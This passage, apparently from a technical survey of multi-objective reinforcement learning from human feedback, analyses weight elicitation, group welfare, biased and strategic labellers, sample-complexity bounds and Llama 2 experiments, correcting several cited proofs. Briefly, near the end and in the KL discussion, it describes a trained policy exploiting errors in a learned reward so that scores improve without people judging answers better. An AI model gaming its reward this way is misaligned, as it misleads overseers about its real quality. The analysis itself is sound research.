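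The estimated weights enter the online theorem through the target set. Xiong and Singh state in a supporting lemma that a weight error of $\varepsilon$ moves the boundary of the set by at most $m^{3/2}B\varepsilon/|p|$, where $p$ is the exponent of the aggregation rule. The lemma is false for negative $p$ if someone gives an objective no weight. Take $p = -1$, a threshold of 0.5, $B = 1$ and true weights of (1, 0). The vector (0.5, 0.001) is acceptable. With estimated weights of (0.99, 0.01), the nearest acceptable vector is about 0.07 away, but the lemma's bound is 0.028. In such cases the distance shrinks with the square root of the weight error, so a weight error of order $1/\sqrt T$ moves the target set by order $T^{-1/4}$. If every weight is above a fixed positive level, the rate is again $1/\sqrt T$, with a constant that depends on that level.

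### When people report what is easy to see

The reporting model assumes that people notice every difference and choose which one to report by importance. Suppose someone gives harmlessness a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness a weight of 0.3, and two answers differ by 2 on each objective. The model predicts that 69% of this person's reports would name harmlessness. Now suppose the person recognises only a quarter of the harms they would have reported, and otherwise comments on helpfulness. Harmlessness then appears in only 17% of reports, and the learner's estimate of its weight settles at 0.11.

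More reports only make the learner more confident that the weight on harmlessness is 0.11. With that weight, the learner prefers policy A, whose regret under the person's true weights stays at 0.32 per round. Xiong and Singh's theorem does not cover this case because the reporting model is wrong.

How decisively people choose can cause a similar error. When two objectives differ by 1 each, the more important one receives at most 73% of reports under the model, even if it has all the weight. A person with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 who consistently reports whichever objective matters more could exceed that share, and the learner would then estimate the other objective's weight as zero.

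A developer can detect some of these failures by checking how the share of reports changes with the estimated difference. Under the model, a large enough difference on any objective with positive weight attracts nearly all the reports. If the share of reports citing harm never exceeds 25%, however dangerous the answer is, people are missing harms. But if poor visibility only scales $w_i$ in the exponent, the developer can estimate only the product of visibility and weight from the reports, and needs a different kind of question to separate the two.

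### Weights from overall comparisons

Overall comparisons force people to make the trade-off. If someone prefers A to B overall, and the choice is noiseless, helpfulness must have more than half of the weight. Policy C, with the vector (0.4, 0.4), is useful to ask about because comparing it with A or B tests other thresholds. C ties with A when helpfulness has 37.5% of the weight and with B when it has 62.5%.

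Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) build a method on such questions in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*. The learner knows the decision process and the reward vectors, but not each user's weights. The number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. People cannot easily judge a policy from its description, so in a second version they compare two small weighted sets of example trajectories.

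A learner can often choose well without knowing the weights precisely. If it chooses between policies A and B by majority vote over $n$ independent overall comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, it picks the worse policy with probability at most about $e^{-ng^2/8}$, where $g$ is the better policy's advantage. Mistakes are most likely when the two policies are nearly tied, but the loss from a mistake is $g$, which is then small. The expected loss is therefore at most about $g\,e^{-ng^2/8}$, which is largest at $g = 2/\sqrt n$, where it is about $1.2/\sqrt n$. After 100 comparisons, the expected loss is at most about 0.12 for any weights.

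The order $1/\sqrt n$ is also minimax for this choice, so no method can improve on it in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Consider two people, one whose weight on helpfulness is about $1/\sqrt n$ above one half and one whose weight is about $1/\sqrt n$ below. They need different policies, but $n$ comparisons are not enough to tell reliably which of the two people made them.

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, estimate the weights on $m$ objectives by logistic regression of overall choices on differences between reward vectors. They claim that order $m\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are enough to recover the weights, and hence the Pareto optimal outcomes, to within $\varepsilon$, and that order $m/\varepsilon^2$ are necessary.

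The proofs do not establish this as written. For the upper bound, they show that the error in the weights is of the order of the square root of the error in the loss. Guaranteeing an error of $\varepsilon$ in the weights therefore requires an error of $\varepsilon^2$ in the loss, which takes order $m/\varepsilon^4$ comparisons by their own formula. With nine objectives and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 90,000 comparisons instead of 900, ignoring constants. The claimed rate is still plausible, because Zhu and colleagues' lemma for fitted rewards gives it when the $m$ rewards are used as the features and the compared pairs cover every trade-off well.

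The lower-bound proof compares two weight vectors that differ by a small angle $\varepsilon$, but it sets the second entry of one vector to 0 when it should be $\sin\varepsilon$. With that corrected, only one of the $m-1$ pairs in the example is highly informative, and for small $\varepsilon$ the argument gives a lower bound of order $m/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. But the argument assumes that pairs arrive at random. A learner that could choose its pairs would ask about the informative one every time and would need only order $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to tell these two vectors apart.

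Asking people to help find the Pareto optimal policies is also odd when the reward vectors are known, since that set doesn't depend on anyone's weights. The comparisons are useful for choosing a policy within it. Cherukuri and Lala's conclusion describes minimax results about regret under an unknown utility function, but their theorems concern the number of comparisons and do not bound regret. Their formula for regret subtracts one policy's performance vector from another's, and they don't explain how to turn the difference into a number.

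A developer who already has per-objective labels needs little extra data to learn the weights from overall comparisons. Fitting an overall reward directly could mean estimating 1,000 coefficients, one for each feature, while fitting weights to nine known rewards means estimating nine. Overall comparisons also let the learner adjust for differences in the rewards' units. If clearer guidelines double every difference in fitted harmlessness, the harmlessness weight that best fits the same overall choices halves, and the trade-off stays the same. This adjustment works only if the learner doesn't force the fitted weights to add up to one.

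### Letting people answer "incomparable"

An overall comparison can force someone to choose when they see no clear winner. Drago and colleagues offer four labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. They ask that a suitable model's most likely label be a preference for one answer when it is far better on every objective, "equally good" when the answers are equal on every objective, and "incomparable" when each answer is far better on some objective.

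Their own model gives each label a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The scores for preferring the first or second answer are plus and minus half the sum of the reward differences. "Equally good" has a constant score $\alpha$, and the score for "incomparable" is

$$\gamma_c\sqrt{m}\,\mathrm{std}(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_m) + \alpha_c,$$

where $\mathrm{std}$ is the standard deviation of the differences, $\gamma_c$ sets the sensitivity to conflict and $\alpha_c$ is a constant. Take the full and cautious answers about ibuprofen, with rewards of (3, 1) and (2, 3), and set $\alpha = \gamma_c = 1$ and $\alpha_c = 0$. The model then predicts "incomparable" 63% of the time, "equally good" 20%, a preference for the cautious answer 12% and a preference for the full answer 5%.

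Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no suitable model has a loss that is convex in the reward differences for every label. In their model with the same settings, for example, the loss for the label "incomparable" (its negative log-probability) is about 0.07 when the differences are (3, −3) or (−3, 3), because the label is nearly certain at both points. Halfway between them, where the answers are equal, the loss is 1.74, and a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

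Because the loss isn't convex, fitting the model may end at a local minimum, which is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall. Drago and colleagues bound the divergence between the true label probabilities and those from the best overall fit by a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Their bound for a local minimum has an additional term proportional to how often people answer "incomparable", the label that reveals a conflict between objectives. This term doesn't shrink with more data. With two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the best overall fit in time polynomial in the number of comparisons, for a fixed number of features. Per-objective comparisons avoid the problem, since each linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry model has a convex loss.

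The learner can also infer little about weights from the labels. In this model, a clear preference depends on the unweighted sum of the rewards, so any difference in importance is already part of their scale. With enough data, the learner can find the policy that maximises this sum, but someone who wants a different balance still has to specify it. With two objectives, the learner can also recover both rewards, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards produce the same labels.

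### What each method asks for and guarantees

| Method | What people do | What the learner needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced weights, Wu and colleagues | State numbers each round | Known reward functions | Cumulative regret of order $\sqrt{\min\{m,s\}H^2saT}$ |
| Announced weights, Zhang and colleagues | State numbers each round | Observed rewards, continued use of every basis policy | Cumulative regret of order $H\sqrt{C(1+\Gamma)T}$ |
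| Reported objective, Xiong and Singh | Name one objective and judge it | Correct reporting model, $\gamma > 0$ | Gap of the final mixture of order $1/(\gamma\sqrt T)$ |
| Overall comparisons, Cherukuri and Lala | Pick the better option overall | Known reward vectors | Claimed: order $m/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons; no regret bound |
| "Incomparable" label, Drago and colleagues | Choose one of four labels | Features, number of objectives | Error in label probabilities; no regret bound |

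The methods with regret bounds for every round ask people for numbers they may not be able to supply. Overall comparisons ask for something easier, and a regret bound follows from results already in the literature, although none of these papers derives it. Suppose the rewards are known, the aggregation rule is a weighted sum, and the learner spends $N$ rounds collecting overall comparisons that cover every trade-off. The squared error in its weights is then of order $m/N$. With a KL penalty, the loss per round is proportional to the squared error divided by $\beta$. If no round can cost more than 1, then up to constants

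$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \;\le\; N + \frac{mT}{\beta N},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{mT/\beta}$ when $N = \sqrt{mT/\beta}$. With nine objectives, $\beta = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, the learner asks for 300 overall comparisons, and its regret bound is about 600, or 0.06 per round. If the rewards are themselves estimates, their errors cause a further loss in every round, and more overall comparisons cannot remove it.

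## Groups that disagree and labels that are wrong

Suppose 100 people compare the full and cautious answers about ibuprofen, and 73 prefer the full one. They may all hold the same view, with each person choosing the full answer 73% of the time, or they may be divided, with 73 people always choosing it and 27 never choosing it. A developer who stores only the totals can't distinguish these cases, but could do so by asking everyone again once they have forgotten the first question. About 61% of people will give the same answer twice if they all hold the same view, compared with 100% if they are divided.

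Repeating the question doesn't reveal why people differ. Some of the 27 may care more about caution, which is a legitimate aim, while some of the 73 may be mistaken because they don't know that the drugs interact. Theorists model these cases differently. For legitimate disagreement, they estimate what each group wants and look for a policy that serves every group. For mistakes, they assume one correct answer and limit how far the labels can depart from it.

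### Keeping track of who said what

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the problem with ignoring groups using three alternatives, here called X, Y and Z. Half the population gives them rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first half prefers X to Y in 62% of comparisons and the second half does in 38%, so the pooled share is 50%. The other two pairs also tie, so a single reward fitted to the pooled labels can't distinguish the three alternatives.

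If the developer records which party gave each label, the learner can fit a separate reward for each of the two parties. These rewards show that Y is a compromise that gives each party 1/2, while X and Z each leave one party with nothing. Y therefore wins under Egalitarian welfare (the minimum across parties) and Nash welfare (the geometric mean). Under Utilitarian welfare (the average), all three alternatives score 1/2, so knowing the parties doesn't break the tie.

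Y wins outright only because Zhong and colleagues restrict this part of their theory to deterministic policies, which always give the same answer to the same prompt. A policy that chose between X and Z by coin toss would tie with Y, because it also gives each party an expected reward of 1/2.

Pooling can also pick the wrong winner when options are judged by their plain average reward. Suppose 30% of people prefer X to Z by 4 units of reward and 70% prefer Z by 1 unit. X's average reward is higher by 0.5. But however strong their preference, the minority can vote for X at most 100% of the time, so X wins only 48% of pooled comparisons.

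The offline method of Zhong and colleagues fits the groups' rewards jointly, using their shared $k$-dimensional subspace, and picks the policy with the highest welfare under cautious reward estimates. With $G$ groups and $n$ comparisons from each, its welfare is below that of the best deterministic policy by at most order

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(k^2+\frac{d\,k^2\log d}{G}+\log\frac{G}{\delta}\right)},$$

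with probability at least $1-\delta$. The root is the error bound given earlier for jointly fitted rewards, with groups in place of objectives, and $C^*$ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy for the worst-covered group. If groups supply different amounts of data, the smallest amount replaces $n$. A developer with 10,000 comparisons from each of 23 groups and 100 from the last therefore gets the guarantee for 100. No method can improve on order $C^*\sqrt{k/n}$ in the worst case.

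The bound has the same order for all three kinds of welfare, but the constants differ. Errors in the rewards change the average or the minimum by no more than the largest single error. They can change the geometric mean by more, up to the largest error multiplied by the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest. If rewards lie between 0.1 and 2.1, that ratio is 21. Adding 1.9 to every reward lowers the ratio to 2, which tightens the bound, but it also makes the geometric mean behave more like the plain average, which protects the worst-off group less.

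For Nash welfare, the chosen policy is also approximately Pareto optimal. No other deterministic policy can leave every group at least as well off and raise one group's value by more than a fraction $\tau$, where $\tau$ is of order $G$ times the bound above. This guarantee is weak when there are many groups. With 24 groups and a bound of 0.05, $\tau$ is 1.2, so another policy could still more than double one group's value without lowering any other group's.

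In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. Zhong and colleagues fitted one pooled reward that weighted every comparison equally and another that weighted every party equally. A substantial gap remained for both as the data grew, so the main problem was pooling rather than unequal sample sizes.

When preferences run in a cycle, no rewards exist to fit. Zhong and colleagues then average the parties' winning margins (the chance of winning minus the chance of losing), subtract an allowance for sampling error, and compute a von Neumann winner, the mixture that does best against its strongest opponent. With $s$ possible prompts and $a$ alternatives, no opponent beats this mixture by an average margin of more than

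$$8a\,\log\frac{4Gsa^2}{\delta}\,\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

where $C$ is another coverage factor. For three alternatives, two parties, one prompt, $C = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a margin of 0.1 requires about 3 million comparisons from each party. The bound is probably very loose, because in a simulation of this size the error was already falling towards zero between 400 and 4,000 comparisons. $C$ also contains the inverse of each prompt's probability, so the method is better suited to a short list of questions than to open-ended chat.

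Averaging the margins loses the information that revealed the compromise. In the example with X, Y and Z, every average margin is zero, so every mixture is a von Neumann winner. Here the party labels only ensure that each party counts equally.

### Consensus between groups

In Xiong and Singh's model, all groups share the same reward for each objective but differ in their weights, the exponent $p$ of their aggregation rule and the threshold $c$ they require. The model therefore treats disagreement about which answer is more harmful as an error, and disagreement about how much harm matters as legitimate. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and a developer who wants to respect that would need separate rewards for each group.

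Each group $g$ has a target set $W_g$ of acceptable reward vectors. Xiong and Singh's first aim, consensus, is to minimise the distance to the vectors that every group accepts:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{dist}\Big(S(\pi),\;\bigcap_{g=1}^{G}W_g\Big).$$

An intersection of convex sets is convex, so the projection algorithm runs without changes. Each round, it reweights the objectives towards those on which the average policy falls short. The offline and online guarantees keep the same rates.

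The intersection of target sets of this kind can't be empty. A vector whose entries all equal the highest threshold satisfies every group, because any weighted $p$-norm of equal entries is their common value. The intersection could be empty if groups also set upper limits. For instance, if one group wanted at most 0.2 for humour and another wanted at least 0.5, the algorithm would have nothing to project onto.

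A more likely problem is that no policy can reach the intersection. As with a single target set, the algorithm then approaches the closest attainable vector. In the earlier example, policy A has a reward of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, and policy B has the reverse. Suppose one group requires 0.8 on helpfulness and the other requires 0.8 on harmlessness. The two rewards of any mixture sum to 1, so no mixture satisfies both groups. The even mixture is closest, and it leaves each group 0.3 short.

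This outcome does not depend on group size, so ten people with a demanding threshold count as much as a million others. Groups can also gain by exaggerating their needs. If the second group claims to need 1.0 on harmlessness, the closest mixture becomes (0.4, 0.6), which gives that group 0.1 more than before.

Consensus is close to an egalitarian rule across groups. If every group is within $D$ of its own target set, raising all $m$ objectives by $D$ would satisfy every group, and the length of that move is $\sqrt{m}\,D$. So the distance to the intersection of the target sets is at least the worst-off group's distance and at most $\sqrt{m}$ times it, however many groups there are.

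Xiong and Singh tested consensus between two simulated groups on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For harmlessness and humour, their method came closer to the intersection than a max–min baseline for three of five sets of weights. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it came closer for four of five. But in those tests the second group required only that neither reward be negative, which the first group's target set already required, so there was effectively one group.

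### Malfare and its slower rate

A developer who wants group sizes to matter can use Xiong and Singh's other aim, which minimises a "malfare" function that combines the groups' separate distances. With positive group weights $\zeta_g$ that add up to one and an exponent $q \ge 1$, their theorems measure

$$D_q(\pi)=\Big(\sum_{g=1}^{G}\zeta_g\,\mathrm{dist}\big(S(\pi),W_g\big)^{2q}\Big)^{1/(2q)}.$$

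In the example, suppose the group that wants helpfulness has 75% of the weight. At $q = 1$, the best mixture leaves that group 0.15 short of its target and the other group 0.45 short. At $q = 2$, the shortfalls are about 0.25 and 0.35, and both approach 0.3 as $q$ grows. A larger exponent gives large groups less influence and gives more protection to whichever group is furthest from its target. Malfare is still defined when the groups' target sets have no point in common.

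The drawback is that the guarantee tightens more slowly as $q$ grows. For whole-number $q$, the part of the gap that depends on the number of rounds falls as $T^{-1/(2q)}$. Halving this part takes 4 times as many rounds at $q = 1$ and 16 times as many at $q = 2$. If the constant is 1, reducing it to 0.1 takes 100 rounds at $q = 1$, 10,000 at $q = 2$ and a million at $q = 3$.

This rate looks avoidable when the rewards are known, although the paper doesn't make the following argument. If some policy satisfies every group, the developer can run the consensus algorithm instead. $D_q$ never exceeds the distance to the intersection, so it falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ for every $q$. If no policy satisfies every group, the sum inside $D_q$ stays above zero. Each step of the malfare algorithm moves towards the policy that lowers this sum fastest, and by a standard analysis the sum's excess over its minimum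 falls as $1/T$, up to a logarithmic factor. When the sum is well above zero, taking its root doesn't change that rate, so the gap in $D_q$ eventually falls nearly as $1/T$ too. The slow rate therefore matters mainly when the groups' aims are almost compatible.

The offline bound also has a statistical part that grows in proportion to the number of groups. This is surprising, since the groups share their rewards and a new group adds nothing new to estimate. The factor comes from a loose step in the proof that sums the groups' contributions to the weights, and it disappears if that step uses the fact that the $\zeta_g$ sum to one.

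### Labels that depart from one correct answer

Shi and colleagues study the opposite case, in which one ideal judge defines the right answer and labellers depart from it. In each of $T$ rounds, $J$ labellers compare the learner's output with one from a fixed reference policy. If $p_t^*$ is the ideal chance of preferring the learner's output and $p_{t,j}$ is the chance that labeller $j$ does, the assumption is

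$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big|p_{t,j}-p_t^*\big|\le\omega\qquad\text{for every } j.$$

Regret is the shortfall in the ideal chance of beating the reference policy, added up over the rounds. In the one-step setting, it is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T/J}+\omega,$$

ignoring logarithms and the number of reward features. The first term comes from random noise, which averages out across labellers. The second comes from bias, which need not average out, because all the labellers may be wrong in the same direction. When the learner must also discover how actions change the state, the bound has a further term of order $\sqrt{T}$ that extra labellers don't reduce.

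Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have worst-case regret of lower order than the larger of $\sqrt{T/J}$ and $\omega$. The $\omega$ bound can be seen in a case with two answers, one of which beats the reference with probability $1/2+\omega/T$ and the other with probability $1/2$. If all the labellers toss coins, they stay within their budget and their labels give no information about which answer is better. The learner then picks the worse answer half the time on average and loses about $\omega/2$ in total.

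Handling bias badly can lead to much higher regret. The naive approach pools all the labels, fits a model as if they were unbiased and explores optimistically with error margins that allow only for random noise. Shi and colleagues state that its regret can be of order $\omega\sqrt{T}$, although their proof takes the hard case from research on linear bandits with corrupted rewards instead of constructing it. With $T = 10{,}000$, $J = 4$ and $\omega = 50$, and ignoring constants, their own algorithm has a regret of about $50 + 50 = 100$, or 0.01 per round, while naive pooling can have a regret of 5,000, or 0.5 per round.

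The difference comes from how much a single label can shift the estimate. A biased label distorts the estimate most where the learner has few other labels to compare it with. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to comparisons its model is very uncertain about, which limits the effect of each one.

In this example, more labellers would help only a little, because going from 4 to 100 lowers the noise term from 50 to 10 but leaves the bias term at 50. The budget is also strict, since a total of 50 over 10,000 rounds allows an average departure of only half a percentage point. Suppose labellers miss a drug interaction on 2% of prompts, and this lowers the chance that they prefer the safer answer from 88% to 50%. The average departure is then 0.76 points, so $\omega$ is 76 after 10,000 rounds and 760 after 100,000. If labellers never stop missing the interaction, $\omega$ grows in proportion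 to $T$ and the regret bound is no longer sublinear.

The algorithm also needs an upper limit on $\omega$ in advance. Shi and colleagues suggest $\sqrt{T/J}$. This leaves the order of the bound unchanged if the true $\omega$ is lower, but if it is higher, the only guarantee is that regret can't exceed $T$.

Using this model for legitimate disagreement would make the bound useless. If the two parties in the example with X, Y and Z compare X with Y in every round, and the ideal is the pooled 50%, each party departs from it by 12 points each time. Treating wrong labels as legitimate disagreement is also a mistake. A labeller who misses harms and counts as a separate party could determine the outcome under Egalitarian welfare, because that rule gives priority to whoever is worst off according to the labels.

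Shi and colleagues leave multiple true objectives to future work. Applying their method to each objective separately would require an ideal judge and a budget $\omega_i$ for every objective, as well as $J$ labels on every objective for each pair. With nine objectives and four labellers, that is 36 labels per round. The learner would also need one policy for all the objectives, since separate runs would each explore with a different policy. It could choose the policy that maximises a weighted sum of the optimistic winning probabilities. If the original analysis carries over, regret in that weighted sum would be at most of order

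$$\sqrt{T/J}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\omega_i.$$

Under the minimum rule, the same argument gives a bound of $m\sqrt{T/J}+\sum_i\omega_i$, so the bias on each objective is added in full. With two objectives, the same $T$ and $J$, and budgets of 50 for helpfulness and 500 for harmlessness, the bound is about 325 for equal weights and 650 for the minimum rule.

### Labellers who misreport on purpose

Labellers who care about the trained policy may lie to influence it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who each have a reward function but may label as if they had a different one. An algorithm is strategyproof if no labeller can expect to gain by doing this, whatever the others report. The aim is to maximise the labellers' average reward.

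They prove that the method of Zhong and colleagues is not strategyproof, using an example with two labellers who each care about a different feature. One option has feature values (1/2, 1/2) and the other has (3/4, 0). With honest labels, the method chooses the first option, which gives each labeller a reward of 1/2. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as strongly as they like the first, the method switches to the second option. The first labeller's reward rises to 3/4, the other's drops to zero, and the average falls from 1/2 to 3/8. In the worst case, one dishonest labeller can reduce the average from nearly the highest possible value to nearly zero.

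A strategyproof algorithm, under which no labeller gains by lying, can do just as badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $J$ labellers, every such algorithm has a worst-case gap of at least $(J-1)/J$ on problems where rewards reach 1, and in the worst case achieves at most $1/J$ of the best average reward, however many comparisons it collects. The proof treats the learning problem as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed alternatives. With non-negative rewards, a developer who knew each person's favourite could reach the limit of $1/J$ by following the choice of a randomly picked labeller. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but with ten labellers the policy might achieve only a tenth of the best average reward.

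A compromise is to make lying nearly pointless. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each labeller's reward coefficients and take the median for each feature, with an allowance for estimation error. If three labellers have coefficients of −1, 0.2 and 1, the last one can claim 10 without moving the median, whereas the mean would jump from about 0.07 to 3.07. The most that anyone can gain by lying is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, times a factor for how well that labeller's comparisons cover every possible policy. Covering only the best policy isn't enough, because a liar could steer the learner towards any of them. Ignoring coverage and logarithms, the policy's gap is at most of order

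$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{J}}+J\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With two features, reducing each term to 0.1 takes 200 labellers, each making 8 million comparisons. The first term also relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of labellers grows, which fails when preferences are lopsided. If 60% of people don't care about a feature and 40% have a coefficient of 1, the median tends to 0 and the mean to 0.4.

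The method also requires that policies can set the average of each feature independently of the others. If the features are the objectives themselves, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and each labeller's coefficients are weights on them, then some policy must maximize all the objectives at once. Labellers with positive weights would all want that policy and would have no reason to lie about their weights.

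## What the guarantees say about trained language models

For a developer setting a labelling budget, the theorems give the number of comparisons to buy only up to constants, which are very large at realistic settings. The factor $e^{B}$ is about 148 when rewards lie between 0 and $B = 5$, and $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000 when the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1.

### How many labels the bounds require

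The proof of Xiong and Singh's online theorem also contains $e^{4/\beta}$, which is about $2\times10^{17}$. The corrected factor, $e^{4B/\beta}$, is about $7\times10^{86}$. The bound falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the number of rounds needed grows with the square of these factors. Even if every polynomial factor equals 1, the corrected bound drops below one unit of reward only after about $10^{178}$ rounds.

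Their offline theorem has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, but it depends heavily on coverage. The last lines of its proof limit the statistical part of the gap to order

$$\frac{m^{3/2}\,(3+e^{B})\,\sqrt{d+\log(1/\delta)}}{\lambda_{\min}^{2}\,\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of feature differences, which measures how much the stored pairs differ in the direction they cover worst. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so $\lambda_{\min}$ cannot exceed $4/d$. With two objectives, 1,000 features, $B = 5$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the best possible coverage, the bound falls below one unit of reward after about $7\times10^{17}$ comparisons per objective. With ten features, it takes about 90 million.

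That number is large mostly because the proof is loose. The derivation given earlier for a closely related method, with one coverage factor per objective, requires at most about $2\times10^{11}$ comparisons in the same case with 1,000 features. This tighter argument reduces the number by a factor of several million without changing how the learner behaves. The large-sample variance that Zhu and colleagues calculate implies that the typical error on the stored pairs falls below 1 after about 150,000 comparisons, even if the two answers in every pair differ by the full range of rewards.

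Exponential factors are common in this literature. A bound in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) contains $Re^{2R}$, where $R$ is the reward range, multiplied by a coverage term and divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. At $R = 5$, guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 requires about 12 billion comparisons, before counting the coverage term.

These bounds are therefore more useful for relative questions, such as which objective most needs more labels, and are no help in choosing how many labels to collect. To choose that number, the developer has to measure a learning curve by fitting the rewards to a tenth, a quarter and a half of the labels and checking how fast the error on fresh pairs falls.

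### What extra labels can buy

Regret bounds measure the distance to the best policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, instead ask how far above the reference policy any learner can get with $M$ comparisons. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and it suits a given prompt with probability $p$. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $K$, its expected gain in reward is at most

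$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The logarithm arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The labels give no information about any other answer. Even a learner that knew the exact rewards of the suitable answers could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

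With $p = 0.01$ and no binding limit on $K$, the gain is at most $3.3\sigma$ with 10,000 comparisons and $4.5\sigma$ with a million, so a hundredfold increase in labels raises the upper bound by 37%. Aouad and colleagues describe a scheme that compares about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers with one another and ranks them by their share of wins. With 300,000 comparisons, this pool contains only about 775 answers, but for large $M$ and $K$ the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound.

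They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. This model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts, and they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels. The formula fitted the measured gains with an $R^2$ between 97% and 99%. It also implies that $K$, which sets how hard to optimise, should grow with $\log(pM)$. At $p = 0.01$, this means $K$ rises from about 4.6 at 10,000 comparisons to 9.2 at a million. A smaller $K$ leaves information in the labels unused, and a larger one lets the policy exploit errors in the learned reward.

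This slow growth is compatible with regret bounds that shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ because the two results rest on opposite assumptions about generalisation. In the linear model, comparing two answers gives information about every other answer with similar features, so the learner eventually knows the whole reward function. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the reward of one answer reveals nothing about another's. Real language models lie between these cases, and the close fit suggests that at this scale, gains from additional labels diminish much as they would without generalisation between answers.

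Because the ceiling grows slowly with the number of comparisons, splitting them among objectives lowers it only slightly. If we apply the formula to each objective separately, dividing a million comparisons equally among nine objectives lowers the ceiling for each from $4.5\sigma$ to $3.9\sigma$. This is an extrapolation, since Aouad and colleagues study a single reward.

### The experiments on Llama 2

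Xiong and Singh ran all their tests on Llama 2. They fine-tuned it on a public Anthropic dataset to obtain the reference policy, then trained one policy each for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. For pairs of objectives, they compared the projection method with three baselines. The first averages the parameters of the single-objective policies, and the second combines their output probabilities in a weighted product with fixed weights. The third trains a new policy on the aggregated reward of each answer.

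The table gives the distance from the target set for the weighted $p$-norm with $p = 1/2$. Lower is better, and the first weight in each pair is for harmlessness.

| Weights | Helpfulness: projection | Helpfulness: best baseline | Humour: projection | Humour: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.229 | 0.555 | 0.335 | 0.337 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.578 | 0.572 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.015 | 0.078 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
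| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.067 | 0.707 | 0.630 | 0.722 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.184 | 1.137 | 0.217 | 0.391 |

For harmlessness and helpfulness, the projection method was closest to the target with all five sets of weights, often by a wide margin. For harmlessness and humour, it was clearly closest with two sets of weights, within 0.003 of the best baseline with two others, and slightly farther from the target than the best baseline with the fifth. The most informative baseline is the weighted product with fixed weights. It uses the same formula and single-objective policies as the projection method, so any difference between them comes from the choice of weights. The third baseline is at a disadvantage because it aggregates each answer's rewards before averaging, while the distance to the target depends on the averages.

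In a second test, the rule was the minimum and the baseline was a max–min method, which trains a policy to raise the lowest reward. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two rewards was 0.034 with the projection method and −0.135 with the baseline. For harmlessness and humour, however, the projection method's rewards were 1.097 and 1.297, while the baseline's were 1.530 and 1.146. The baseline therefore had the larger minimum, although Xiong and Singh describe their own method's performance as better. The baseline was also closer overall to the target, which was 1.5 for each objective (a distance of 0.35, compared with 0.45).

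The projection method lost by more in some of the consensus tests between two groups. With equal weights on harmlessness and humour, it finished 0.708 from the target, compared with 0.429 for a variant of the max–min method. Xiong and Singh give no error bars for any of these results, so the narrow wins and losses should count as ties.

The algorithm they tested also differs from the ones they analysed:

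- It used ready-made reward models, whereas the theorems concern rewards that the learner fits to comparisons.
- It collected no human comparisons during training, so the tests do not bear on the online theorem.
- It averaged the directions of past rounds, which set the weights, instead of averaging the reward vectors.
- It ran for seven rounds and estimated each expected reward from 100 samples.

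Seven rounds are too few for the theory to guarantee anything useful. With two objectives and $B = 5$, the iteration term $R/\sqrt{T}$, with $R = \sqrt{m}B$, is still about 2.7, more than half the range of each reward. If an answer's reward has a standard deviation of 1, an average over 100 samples has a standard error of 0.1. The good results for helpfulness show that adjusting the weights can work well in practice, but they don't confirm the theorems or depend on them.

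### How an accurate reward model can produce a bad policy

Every distance in these experiments comes from the reward models' scores, so a policy can move closer to the target without any person judging its answers more harmless. Low regret on learned rewards implies low regret on true rewards only if the reward models stay accurate on the answers that become common through training.

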